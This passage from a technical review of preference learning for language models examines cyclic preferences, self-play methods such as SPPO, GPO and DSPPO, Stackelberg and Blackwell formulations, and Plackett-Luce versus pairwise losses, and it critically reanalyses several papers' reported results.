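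As on the original RewardBench, no item requires a model to represent a cycle. The hybrid's gain is also modest compared with what other changes to training can achieve. Malik and colleagues' own Bradley-Terry model, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averages 72.1 on the five domains other than Ties, compared with 70.2 for the 2+1 hybrid and 69.4 for Huang and colleagues' Bradley-Terry model. These averages exclude Ties because its scoring may differ.

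### What happened to the earlier advantage

Huang and colleagues also ran the original RewardBench, which allows a direct comparison with Zhang and colleagues' results on Gemma:

| Source of the Gemma-2B averages | Bradley-Terry | 2 coordinates | 4 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 74.85 | 80.33 | 80.43 |
| Huang and colleagues | 79.76 | 80.99 | 80.79 |

The embedding models scored about the same in both papers, but the Bradley-Terry baseline rose by almost 5 points. So the two-coordinate model's advantage over Bradley-Terry fell from 5.48 points to 1.23.

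A likely reason is the constant of 0.1. Huang and colleagues describe a single loss for all three kinds of model, which divides the Bradley-Terry reward difference by 0.1 too. This is close to the control experiment missing from Zhang and colleagues' paper, and the result suggests that much of the gain Zhang and colleagues reported on Gemma came from the scaling rather than the embeddings. The evidence is indirect, because other training details may differ between the two papers. On Llama, where the original gain was much smaller, the Bradley-Terry baseline hardly changed (90.46, compared with 90.56).

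The hybrid kept a small lead on this benchmark too. Its best versions averaged 82.20 on Gemma and 91.99 on Llama, about 1 point above the best embedding models.

### Removing the parts

Huang and colleagues removed the gate, the clipping and the unit-length rule one at a time, replacing the gate with a learned constant. These are the averages on RewardBench 2:

| Model | Full | No gate | No clipping | No unit length |
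|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, 2+1 | 57.63 | 56.49 | 57.11 | 56.84 |
| Gemma-2B, 4+1 | 57.12 | 56.76 | 57.24 | 56.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2+1 | 70.95 | 70.55 | 70.61 | 69.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4+1 | 70.67 | 71.04 | 70.48 | 71.25 |

The paper concludes that removing these parts makes the model worse, particularly in Focus. Most of the changes lower the average, but three of the twelve raise it. The highest score on Llama, 71.25, comes from a model without the unit-length rule and exceeds the headline figure of 70.95. Removing clipping raised the Focus score of the 4+1 model on Gemma from 77.78% to 81.62%.

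The gate's largest effect, a 1.14-point drop in score when it was removed from the 2+1 model on Gemma, may be partly noise. The hybrid's code builds on Zhang and colleagues' published code, where the gate has no effect in a model with one plane. If the hybrid kept that gate, removing it from a 2+1 model should not change the score.

The ablations are better evidence for the basic idea of combining a reward with an embedding. On Gemma, all eight hybrids scored above both Bradley-Terry and the best embedding model. On Llama, seven of the eight beat Bradley-Terry, but the eight scores span 1.27 points, more than the 0.85-point lead the paper reports.

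### How separate the two parts are

The model's name suggests that the reward captures the ranking and the embeddings capture the cycles. The embedding term is purely cyclic in Balduzzi and colleagues' sense only if every response's average score under it is zero. Huang and colleagues show that this holds if the embeddings average to zero. They justify that condition by assuming the embeddings point evenly in all directions, but requiring them to have unit length does not ensure this.

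They then checked the 2+1 model on Gemma and found a mean of about (0.13, −0.51). They acknowledge that the embedding term may therefore contain some of the ranking. It is possible to work out how much. If m is the mean embedding, then

e(A, B) = e(A − m, B − m) + e(A, m) − e(B, m).

The last two terms are the difference between one number for A and one number for B, so e(A, m) acts as a second reward within the embedding term. With this mean and a gate weight of 1, it can range from -0.53 to 0.53, while the whole embedding term never exceeds 1. A mean this far from zero also shows that the embeddings cluster towards one side of the circle. If all the responses to a prompt lie within a half-circle, the embedding term alone contains no cycle among them, by the same argument that ruled out a dominant response.

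The training loss depends only on the total score, so training does not force the ranking into the reward. A developer could still separate the two after training by sampling several responses to a prompt, subtracting their mean embedding m from each embedding, and adding e(A, m) to the reward of each response A, which would leave every prediction unchanged. The mean embedding has to be zero for each prompt, not just over the whole dataset, because the model never compares responses to different prompts.

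The size of what remained in the embedding term would show how much of the model's predictions is cyclic. Huang and colleagues do not report this size, though they use the unadjusted split to set each part's weight as they train a policy.

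## Training a language model when no response is best

A preference model scores pairs of responses, but training a policy means deciding which individual responses to make more likely. This is easy when one response, called a Condorcet winner in social choice theory, beats every other more than half the time. Every response in a cycle loses to another, so unless a response outside the cycle beats every other response, the policy needs a different target.

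### The preference game

One answer is to treat training as a game between two policies. Both respond to the same prompt, and the payoff to policy π is its win rate against the other policy, π′:

P(π beats π′) = average of P(y beats y′), with y drawn from π and y′ from π′.

The goal is the policy with the best worst case:

max over π, min over π′, of P(π beats π′).

Every policy wins 50% of the time against itself, so no policy can guarantee more than that. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that some policy guarantees 50%, even when preferences are cyclic. This policy is called a von Neumann winner, a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so the game is at a Nash equilibrium.

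In a cycle of three, each response's weight in the equilibrium is proportional to the margin of the comparison between the other two. In the lopsided cycle from the first section, A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The margins over 50% are 40, 10 and 10 points. The 40-point margin is between A and B, so C has a weight of 2/3, and A and B have 1/6 each. Each response then wins half of its comparisons with the mixture.

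Bradley-Terry ranks A first in this example because A beats B by a large margin, but a policy that always produced A would lose to C 60% of the time.

*Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to work on voting by Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984, where it is called the maximal lottery. Munos and colleagues applied the game to language-model training in 2023 as Nash learning from human feedback. Their version penalizes both players for drifting from a reference policy, which makes the equilibrium unique.

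The equilibrium avoids two problems with scalar rewards. If someone adds an exact copy of C, the two copies share C's weight and nothing else changes, whereas copies shifted the ratings in Balduzzi and colleagues' example. The equilibrium also doesn't depend on which pairs the annotators compared. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) points out that in a balanced cycle, Bradley-Terry will put A first if the data lack comparisons of A with C, and B or C first if a different pair is missing. The preference model still has to predict the missing pair correctly, though. Another drawback is that the policy has to randomize, so two users with the same prompt may get quite different responses, and some applications need consistent ones.

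### Self-play with win rates or log-odds

A language model has too many possible responses for anyone to solve the game directly, so developers approach it through self-play. In self-play preference optimization (SPPO), which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, the policy repeatedly competes against its current version. The ideal update is

π_next(y) ∝ π(y) · exp(η · P(y beats π)),

where η sets the size of the step. Responses that beat the current policy more often become more likely.

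In practice, the developer samples K responses to each prompt, and the preference model estimates each one's win rate against the whole sample. Training then adjusts the network to minimize the average of

[log(π_next(y) / π(y)) − η · (estimated win rate − ½)]².

The ½ replaces the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. This is reasonable because the policy's average win rate against itself is ½.

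Zhang and colleagues, who developed the General Preference Model, propose a variant called General Preference Optimization (GPO). It replaces the win rate minus ½ with the response's average preference score against the sample, so it works with log-odds instead of probabilities. If the scores come from a Bradley-Terry model, the average score is the response's reward r minus a constant, and the ideal update multiplies each probability by e^(ηr), then rescales. After t updates, the policy is the starting policy times e^(ηtr), rescaled. This is the usual solution for reward maximization with a KL penalty of strength 1/(ηt), so GPO differs from ordinary reward training only when the preference model isn't Bradley-Terry.

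With a cyclic preference model, SPPO and GPO have different targets. In the lopsided cycle, the log-odds are about 2.20 for A over B and 0.41 for each of the other two links. The same rule for the weights gives:

| Target | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Bradley-Terry reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Equilibrium in win probability | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| Equilibrium in log-odds | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.730 |

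The log-odds equilibrium is not a von Neumann winner in the sense above, because B beats it 51.9% of the time. Zhang and colleagues define the von Neumann winner using log-odds but also equate it with the equilibrium of the win-probability game, which is a different distribution here. The two equilibria are the same when there is a Condorcet winner, which gets all the weight in both, or when the cycle is balanced.

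Log-odds give more influence to near-certain preferences than probabilities do. Raising a win rate from 90% to 99% adds 9 points to the probability but more than doubles the log-odds. Whether this is desirable depends on whether the developer cares more about winning as many comparisons as possible or about avoiding lopsided defeats. On the choice of log-odds as the target, Zhang and colleagues note only that scores, like rewards, can take any value, while probabilities stay between 0 and 1.

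### The average policy and the last one

Both papers that train policies with embedding models prove that self-play approaches the equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of updates. The guarantee applies to the average of all the policies produced during training, which a developer could use by picking one of the saved models at random for each prompt. The experiments, including those behind the headline results, instead evaluate each policy on its own.

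This matters most when preferences are cyclic. Suppose the equilibrium gives every response some weight, and write u(y) for a response's win rate against the current policy minus ½. Under the ideal update, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy changes by

log(average of e^(ηu) over the policy's responses).

This is never negative, because the average of u is zero and the exponential is convex. Each ideal update therefore moves the policy further from the equilibrium, unless every response already wins exactly half the time. The policies circle the equilibrium and drift outward, even as their average approaches it.

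In the lopsided cycle, a policy that starts with equal weights first moves towards A, because A wins most often against an even mixture. With η = 5, three ideal updates produce weights of about 55% on A, 3% on B and 42% on C. C beats this policy 55% of the time.

Most of the experiments also use three updates, and the theorem guarantees very little after so few. The proof in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* bounds a rival's lead over the average policy by roughly √(KL/T), where KL measures how far the rival is from the starting policy and T is the number of updates. Suppose the rival always gives one response, and the starting policy gives that response with probability e^(−100), which is not unusual for a long text. The bound then takes about 40,000 updates to fall to 5 percentage points. Pásztor and colleagues note that some newer algorithms for this game, such as extragradient preference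 optimization, do have guarantees for the last policy.

### Training with the embedding model

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with both algorithms, taking scores from either a Bradley-Terry reward model or their embedding model. They tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge (here GPT-4-Turbo) compares each response with one written by GPT-4-Turbo. The benchmark also gives a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for longer responses. These are the results after the third iteration:

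| Scoring model and algorithm | Win rate | Length-controlled | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.34 | 23.07 | 1,959 |
| 2B Bradley-Terry, SPPO | 42.12 | 40.01 | 2,136 |
| 2B embedding, SPPO | 45.61 | 36.06 | 2,498 |
| 2B Bradley-Terry, GPO | 44.20 | 42.21 | 2,151 |
| 2B embedding, GPO | 48.25 | 37.74 | 2,582 |
| 8B Bradley-Terry, SPPO | 40.92 | 42.55 | 1,948 |
| 8B embedding, SPPO | 41.64 | 39.45 | 2,385 |
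| 8B Bradley-Terry, GPO | 38.56 | 40.37 | 1,969 |
| 8B embedding, GPO | 41.54 | 38.98 | 3,249 |

Over the three iterations, the embedding model had the higher raw win rate in all 12 comparisons but the lower length-controlled win rate in 10 of them. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it had the lower length-controlled rate in 8 of 12. The raw gains therefore seem to come largely from longer responses.

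The last row is the clearest case. Between the second and third iterations, the average length rose from 2,115 to 3,249, while both win rates fell. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers in two-turn conversations on a 10-point scale, this policy scored 7.54, compared with 8.03 before training and 8.26 for its Bradley-Terry counterpart.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the embeddings may better capture the value of comprehensive answers, but they do not test this. They also tried a version of GPO that divides the change in a response's log-probability by the response's length. After one iteration with the 2B models, the length-controlled rates were nearly equal, at 45.55 for the embedding model and 45.51 for Bradley-Terry. But ordinary GPO had reached 55.66 and 53.15 with the same judge, and the new version did not shorten the responses.

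GPO outperformed SPPO in the first two iterations but was behind by the third with both 8B models, although the paper also says that GPO consistently outperforms SPPO. GPO probably led early because it takes bigger steps. A preference score is always at least four times as large as the difference between the corresponding win probability and ½, so GPO changes the policy more at each step unless the developer lowers η.

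None of these benchmarks measures progress towards a von Neumann winner. Measuring that would require testing a policy against many other policies, including ones trained to beat it, but AlpacaEval compares it with a single fixed opponent.

### Changing the weight of the cycles over time

The hybrid model scores a pair as a reward difference plus an embedding term. Huang and colleagues use this split in dynamic self-play preference optimization (DSPPO), which follows the SPPO update but changes the preference score at each iteration t:

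s_t = (1 + λ/√t) · (reward difference) + (1 − λ/√t) · (embedding term).

They reason that a policy should first learn what makes a response good in general and only then learn the finer, cyclic preferences. Their main experiments use λ = 1 and three iterations:

| Iteration | Weight on the reward | Weight on the embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

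The embeddings have no weight in the first iteration and still less than half their normal weight by the third. The schedule would eventually reach the full hybrid model, but training stops long before then, so DSPPO trains the policy on a signal weighted heavily towards the reward throughout.

Huang and colleagues trained an 8B Llama model on prompts from UltraFeedback, sampling five responses to each. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and win rates on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts where the opponent is an early version of GPT-4. All the trained policies are from the third iteration:

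| Training signal | AlpacaEval, 2B scorer | Arena-Hard, 2B scorer | AlpacaEval, 8B scorer | Arena-Hard, 8B scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.13 | 29.9 | 33.13 | 29.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, SPPO | 40.08 | 40.9 | 40.56 | 43.7 |
| Embedding, SPPO | 40.25 | 42.1 | 41.14 | 41.2 |
| Hybrid, SPPO | 43.00 | 43.6 | 40.62 | 44.6 |
| Hybrid, DSPPO | 44.75 | 46.8 | 41.90 | 44.7 |

With the 2B scorer, the hybrid with DSPPO beats Bradley-Terry by almost 5 points on AlpacaEval and 6 on Arena-Hard, and its responses are only slightly longer. With the 8B scorer, both leads shrink to about 1 point. A win rate near 42% on roughly 800 instructions has a standard error of about 1.7 points if each comparison is a simple win or loss, so a 1-point lead could easily be due to chance. On MT-Bench, the 8B hybrid with DSPPO scores 7.86, below both the 8.21 it reaches with ordinary SPPO and the language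 model's 8.07 before training.

Huang and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o-mini, against a human evaluator, who agreed with it on 442 of 500 AlpacaEval pairs. Two other GPT models ranked three of the 8B policies in the same order as the judge did. The team also used the 2B scorers to train a larger policy, Gemma-2-9B-it, which reached 52.20 with the hybrid and DSPPO, compared with 48.79 with Bradley-Terry and SPPO. Both the scorer and the schedule changed in that comparison, so it is unclear which one helped.

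The results give little evidence that the cycles themselves are useful. After the first iteration, when DSPPO uses only the reward, its policies had the highest length-controlled win rates of the four methods with both scorers, although the hybrid with SPPO was ahead on Arena-Hard with the 2B scorer. The reward cannot contain a cycle, so DSPPO gained this early lead without using cycles.

The tests of other values of λ, all with the 8B scorer, are also revealing:

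| λ | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate | 37.27 | 38.66 | 40.21 | 40.62 | 41.09 | 40.85 | 41.54 | 41.90 | 40.15 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that it helps to start with the reward. Their results fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that the reward should have more weight at every stage. A run with fixed weights of, say, 1.6 and 0.4 would help distinguish the two explanations.

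With λ = −2, the weight on the reward is negative in all three iterations, so training pushes the policy towards responses with low rewards. The win rate still rose to 37.27, about 4 points above the untrained model. The embedding term therefore probably contains much information about overall quality, as its nonzero mean suggested, so calling it the cyclic component is misleading.

### Letting a second policy answer the first

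Pásztor and colleagues change the game so that the players move in turn. A leader produces a response, and a follower sees it and tries to produce one that annotators would prefer. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. The leader's best choice, ignoring KL penalties, is the response whose worst matchup is least bad:

max over y, min over y′, of P(y beats y′).

In the lopsided cycle, A and C each win 40% of the time in their worst matchup, while B wins only 10%, so the leader can choose either A or C. The follower answers A with C, or C with B. Neither player needs to randomize, so this approach avoids the main drawback of the Nash equilibrium. The leader's response still loses to the follower's, because every response in a cycle loses to another one.

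The researchers argue that the follower is also useful after training. Suppose that three equally large groups of annotators have the rankings from the Condorcet paradox, and that a user from one group keeps asking for another response until their favorite appears. The Nash policy picks one of the three responses at random each time, so the chance that the user has seen their favorite is 33% after one response, 56% after two and 70% after three. With a follower that always gives the response that beats the previous one, the chances are 33%, 67% and 100%. In this example, though, a Nash policy that never repeated a response would do just as well.

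They tested the method on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, using a preference model based on human ratings of five attributes. The leader was about level with a policy trained by Nash learning, winning 50.3% of comparisons. The follower, which revised the leader's responses, beat the Nash policy 59.4% of the time and the leader 60.5% of the time. The follower's output takes two generations instead of one, but the extra attempt alone does not explain the gain. When the Nash policy revised its own responses, the revisions won only 49.3% of the time. The preference model ranked the five sets of responses consistently, without a cycle. These came from the leader, the follower, the Nash policy, a reward-trained policy and the original model.

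In a larger experiment with an 8B model, the follower's revisions had a length-controlled win rate of 44.57 on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 35.04 for the leader and 8.83 for the model before training. But on IFEval, which automatically checks whether a response obeys precise instructions, the revisions scored 61.92, below both the leader's 71.71 and the original model's 67.46. The researchers suggest that the follower's longer input may be responsible. The method's convergence guarantee, like those for SPPO and GPO, covers only the average policy.

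### Keeping the criteria separate

The methods so far are meant to find a sensible policy even when the overall preferences are cyclic. But some cycles exist only because the comparisons mix several criteria, as in the datasets that Zhang and colleagues built from UltraFeedback. *Back to Blackwell* proposes asking a language-model judge about each criterion separately and training the policy on all the answers. In its experiments, this reduced intransitivity but did not eliminate it, so the method also has to handle cycles within a criterion.

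The natural target is a policy that does well against every rival on every criterion, which Bhatia and colleagues called a Blackwell winner in 2020. With a single criterion, von Neumann's theorem implies that the policy can guarantee the same win rate whether it commits before or after its rival, and self-play relies on this. The theorem no longer applies when there are several criteria. Suppose there are two responses, X and Y, and that one criterion always favours X and the other always favours Y. If the policy commits first, its best option is to produce each half the time, but a rival that always produces Y then limits it to a 25% win rate on the second criterion. If the rival commits first, the policy can copy it and get 50% on both.

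The paper's solution is to restrict the rival. It penalizes the rival's KL divergence from a reference policy, so the policy only has to do well against its neighbours. The paper calls the resulting target a Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner. The penalty also gives the best rival a closed form:

π′(y′) ∝ π_ref(y′) · exp(−P(π beats y′) / β),

where the win probability is for the criterion in question and β sets the strength of the penalty. The rival is the reference policy with extra weight on the responses that beat π most often, so there is no need to train a second model.

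The training algorithm, PROSPER, samples responses from the current policy and the reference policy for each prompt. It then finds the criterion on which the current policy does worst and makes responses more likely if they do well on that criterion, giving more weight to comparisons with the strongest reference responses. This step is simple because the worst case is always a single criterion rather than a blend of several. The researchers report that PROSPER outperformed all their baselines on instruction following and general chat, with models of 3B and 7B parameters.

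Keeping the criteria separate also has a drawback, because someone has to choose them. Since training focuses on the criterion on which the model does worst, one that is badly worded or barely relevant can dominate the training signal for a prompt. An overall verdict hides the trade-offs between criteria, but it lets the annotator decide how much each one matters.

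## Complete rankings of several responses: InstructGPT and the Plackett-Luce model

Most methods for training on partial rankings extend an older practice in which annotators rank several responses to a prompt instead of choosing between two.

### How InstructGPT used rankings

The best-known example is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI trained from GPT-3. Earlier work on summarization had asked annotators to compare two outputs at a time. To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked annotators to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts.

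The researchers then split each ranking into all the comparisons it implied. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 responses give 6 comparisons and 9 give 36. Each comparison went into the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

When the researchers simply shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight comparisons, so one pass updates the model on the same text up to eight separate times. Ouyang and colleagues fixed this by putting all the comparisons for a prompt into the same training step and averaging their losses:

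−[2 / (K(K − 1))] · Σ log σ(r(w) − r(l)),

where the sum runs over every pair in the ranking, with w ranked above l. The overfitting stopped, and the reward model became much more accurate on validation data. Training also became cheaper, because the model had to read each response only once per prompt instead of once per comparison.

Grouping the pairs changes when the updates happen, but the loss still treats the 36 comparisons as separate judgments, even though the annotator produced only one ranking.

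### Picking responses one at a time

The Plackett-Luce model gives a probability for the whole ranking. It describes an annotator who picks the best response from the full set, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Each pick is random, with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the response's reward. The probability of the ranking y₁, y₂, …, y_K, from best to worst, is

P(y₁, y₂, …, y_K) = Π_k [ e^(r(y_k)) / Σ_{j ≥ k} e^(r(y_j)) ].

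The sum in each denominator covers only the responses that the annotator has not yet picked. With two responses, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. The Plackett-Luce formula assumes that the annotator orders every response, so rankings with ties or unranked responses need a modified version.

Suppose responses A, B and C have weights e^r of 4, 2 and 1. The annotator picks A first with probability 4/7, then picks B over C with probability 2/3. The ranking A, B, C therefore has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21, or about 0.381.

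Splitting the ranking gives three comparisons. Under Bradley-Terry, A beats B with probability 4/6, A beats C with probability 4/5, and B beats C with probability 2/3. Their product is 0.356. The two methods also differ on the other five rankings:

| Outcome | Plackett-Luce | Product of the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.381 | 0.356 |
| A, C, B | 0.190 | 0.178 |
| B, A, C | 0.229 | 0.178 |
| B, C, A | 0.057 | 0.044 |
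| C, A, B | 0.095 | 0.044 |
| C, B, A | 0.048 | 0.022 |
| A cycle | 0 | 0.178 |

The products for the six rankings add up to 0.822. The remaining 0.178 is the probability of the two possible cycles, which three independent comparisons could produce but a ranking cannot. Once the annotator has put A above B and B above C, A must be above C. The split loss treats that third comparison as new evidence, with a 20% chance that C will be placed above A.

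Splitting a ranking into pairs still gives each pair the correct probability. The Plackett-Luce probabilities of the three rankings with A above B add up to 0.667, the same as the Bradley-Terry probability. The split only leaves out how the pairs depend on one another.

### What splitting costs

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses both ways of estimating rewards. It assumes that annotators follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly and that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, which is like training only the last layer of a reward model. Under these assumptions, both estimates converge to the true rewards as the number of rankings grows. With enough data, the full Plackett-Luce likelihood is more efficient, meaning its estimates vary less between datasets.

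For a finite number of rankings, Zhu and colleagues' guarantees seem better for the split, because their error bound for the full likelihood grows with the square of K and their bound for the split does not. They think this difference comes from a loose proof. In their simulations, with three features and up to 500 rankings, the full likelihood had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger with nine responses than with four.

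The size of the advantage is easy to calculate when all the responses have equal rewards. With the split loss, one ranking of K responses determines the rewards as precisely as 3K(K − 1) / (2(K + 1)) independent comparisons spread evenly over the pairs. With the full likelihood, one ranking is as informative as 2(K − 1 − 1/2 − … − 1/K) such comparisons.

| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Worth with the split loss | Worth with the full likelihood |
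|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 36 | 10.8 | 12.3 |

A ranking of nine responses therefore gives as much information as 11 or 12 independent comparisons, even though it splits into 36 pairs. A developer who counted all 36 as independent would be far too confident in the estimated rewards. But splitting rankings into pairs loses little of their information. Matching the precision of the full likelihood takes about 6% more rankings when each covers four responses, or 14% more when each covers nine. These figures would change if the rewards were unequal.

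Longer rankings also require more effort from annotators. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to compare no more than seven options at a time, and InstructGPT's longest rankings exceeded that limit.

The advantage of the full likelihood depends on the Plackett-Luce model being right. Suppose that half of the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, so the split loss gives all three the same reward and correctly predicts 50% for each pair. The Plackett-Luce fit gives B a weight √2 times as large as the others and predicts that B beats A 58.6% of the time, because B never comes last and the model can fit that only by giving B a higher reward. If a developer mainly wants accurate pair probabilities, the split loss is safer here, despite its cruder likelihood.

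Neither estimate guarantees a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which a policy that always picks the highest estimated reward falls short of the best reward by at least 0.1 on average, however much data it has. This happens because a rarely compared response can get a high estimate by chance. They solve this by lowering the estimated rewards of responses that the data cover poorly, which works with either estimate.

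### Applying the model to the policy

Developers can also train the policy on rankings directly, without a reward model. Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO; Song et al., 2024) replaces each response's reward with its average log-probability per token under the policy. The Plackett-Luce loss trains the policy to favour the best response over all the others, the second-best over all those below it, and so on. A second loss term trains the policy to reproduce the top response, as in ordinary fine-tuning.

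A closely related method, PL-DPO, uses the implicit reward from direct preference optimization instead. That reward is β times the log of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy.

### Tests of the two losses

Experiments do not consistently favour the full likelihood. In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robots on feedback about short segments of behaviour. Their method, LiRE, ranks the segments in a list and trains a reward model on pairs from the list. They also tried a Plackett-Luce loss on the lists, but the pairwise loss performed better in most cases.

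Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, made a similar comparison with reward models that score images. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that can read images, ranked three, four or five pictures of a simulated robot arm by how close the arm was to finishing its task. The researchers trained reward models on these rankings with each loss, then used the rewards to train the arm. The table gives the average success rate over five runs:

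| Task | Images ranked | Plackett-Luce | Split pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 3 | 74% | 83% |
| Open a drawer | 4 | 86% | 84% |
| Open a drawer | 5 | 81% | 89% |
| Close a door | 3 | 40% | 44% |
| Close a door | 4 | 48% | 52% |
| Close a door | 5 | 54% | 47% |
| Press a button | 3 | 22% | 36% |
| Press a button | 4 | 41% | 45% |
| Press a button | 5 | 26% | 7% |

Plackett-Luce did better in three of the nine comparisons and worse in six. Its largest lead, on the button task with five images, had a p-value of 0.045, which rose to 0.405 after correction for the number of tests. Katkuri and colleagues say Plackett-Luce matches or beats the other methods with at least one ranking size on every task, but this standard lets them choose the best of three sizes after seeing the results. With only five runs per setting and large differences between runs, the experiment could have missed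 a moderate advantage for either loss.

Training rewards on rankings of five images, which contain ten comparisons each, also brought no clear overall benefit over training them on a single comparison between two images per query. With two images, the success rates on the three tasks were 89%, 39% and 38%.

Katkuri and colleagues also describe work by Lee, Yi and Oh, who proved that longer rankings can make Plackett-Luce learning more efficient but found that a method that splits rankings into pairs ran faster and performed better in practice.

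Results from October 2026 are more favourable to the full likelihood. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, trained language models on rankings of five responses. They measured how well each policy's probabilities for the responses reproduced the correct order, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random order. All methods had the same number of training steps:

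| Training method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.031 | −0.043 | 0.439 |
| Split pairs (DPO) | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.448 |
| Plackett-Luce (PL-DPO) | 0.113 | 0.047 | 0.453 |
| f-RPO, total variation | 0.149 | 0.129 | 0.486 |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 0.165 | 0.154 | 0.483 |

PL-DPO beat ordinary DPO on all three models, but by no more than 0.014. On the 1.5B model, the difference was about the size of its standard error.

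The researchers' own method, f-RPO, made a larger difference. It treats training as separating two distributions of responses, one that favours high ranks and one that favours low ranks. A formula called an f-divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are, and each choice of formula gives a different loss. With the reverse KL divergence, the loss for one ranking is

Σ_{i<j} c_ij · [ e^(−r_i) + r_j ],

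where r_i is the implicit reward of the response in position i. The first term pushes the higher response's reward up, and the second pushes the lower one's down. For a given higher response, the weight c_ij grows with the distance between the two positions. In a ranking of five, the first and last responses have a weight of 0.16, compared with 0.04 for the first and second.

The f-RPO loss is a weighted sum over pairs, as the formula above shows, although Haldar and colleagues write it as a sum over positions. They present their results as evidence against reducing rankings to pairs, but f-RPO's advantage over DPO must come from the loss it applies to each pair or from the weights. Comparing DPO with PL-DPO is a better test of the joint likelihood, and the difference in their results is small.

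The paper also proves that, under ideal conditions, f-RPO never gives a lower-ranked response a higher implicit reward than one ranked above it. But the two rewards can be equal. For example, minimizing the total-variation loss exactly would only sort responses into two groups, with no order within either group.

In a test of the policies' generated text, both versions of f-RPO had higher win rates than PL-DPO on all four models. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, the total-variation version beat the untrained model 81% of the time, compared with 57% for PL-DPO. The win rates are not corrected for length, and the test did not include ordinary DPO.

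Haldar and colleagues took all their rankings from a single reward model that scored each response separately, so the rankings are transitive by construction. They also removed prompts where neighbouring scores were less than 0.5 apart, which left 2,279 of 3,854 prompts, all with unusually clear gaps between responses. The results are therefore weak evidence of how these losses handle human preferences that are less consistent or less clear-cut.

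### Why a ranked list cannot contain a cycle

Collecting rankings can also hide intransitive preferences. A ranked list places each response above or below every other, so the pairs taken from it always agree with a single order. If every prompt has only one ranking, the dataset will contain no cycles, even if the annotators' preferences are intransitive.

An annotator who always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A in separate comparisons has to reverse at least one of those choices to rank all three responses. If the annotator reverses one of them at random, the rankings will be A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, each a third of the time. Each preference in the cycle will then have only 67% support in the pooled rankings, though it was unanimous in the separate comparisons. If the annotator instead always puts A first because it appears first on the screen, the ranking will always be A,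 B, C, and the cycle will disappear from the data.

LiRE also hides cycles, but it does so by assuming transitivity for pairs that annotators never compare. Its annotators compare only two segments at a time, and an algorithm builds the list from their answers. An annotator first compares each new segment with one near the middle of the list, and the algorithm then searches the upper or lower half in the same way. Placing 100 segments takes at most 573 comparisons, while the finished list contains 4,950 pairs, so the algorithm infers at least 88% of the pairs.

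Suppose the list already has A above B, and the annotator has the same circular preferences. If the algorithm compares the new segment C with B first, C loses and goes to the bottom. The algorithm never compares C with A, so it records that A beats C, the opposite of what the annotator would have said. If it compares C with A first, C wins and goes to the top, above B, even though the annotator prefers B to C. The order of the comparisons therefore determines the ranking, and the training data contain no sign of a conflict.

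Choi and colleagues acknowledge that transitivity may not always hold, and report that LiRE still works with noisy answers and with real human feedback. However, tolerance of random errors does not show that LiRE can handle stable cycles, because in a stable cycle the inferred comparison is wrong every time.

Pooling rankings from several annotators can reintroduce conflicts. In the Condorcet paradox, none of the three rankings contains a cycle, but the majority preferences do. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. At that rate, two people ranking the same nine responses would disagree on about 10 of the 36 pairs. Pooled complete rankings must still obey the triangle inequality, which limits average support across the three pairs in a three-response cycle to two-thirds. A cycle with higher average support can appear only when annotators judge the pairs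 separately.

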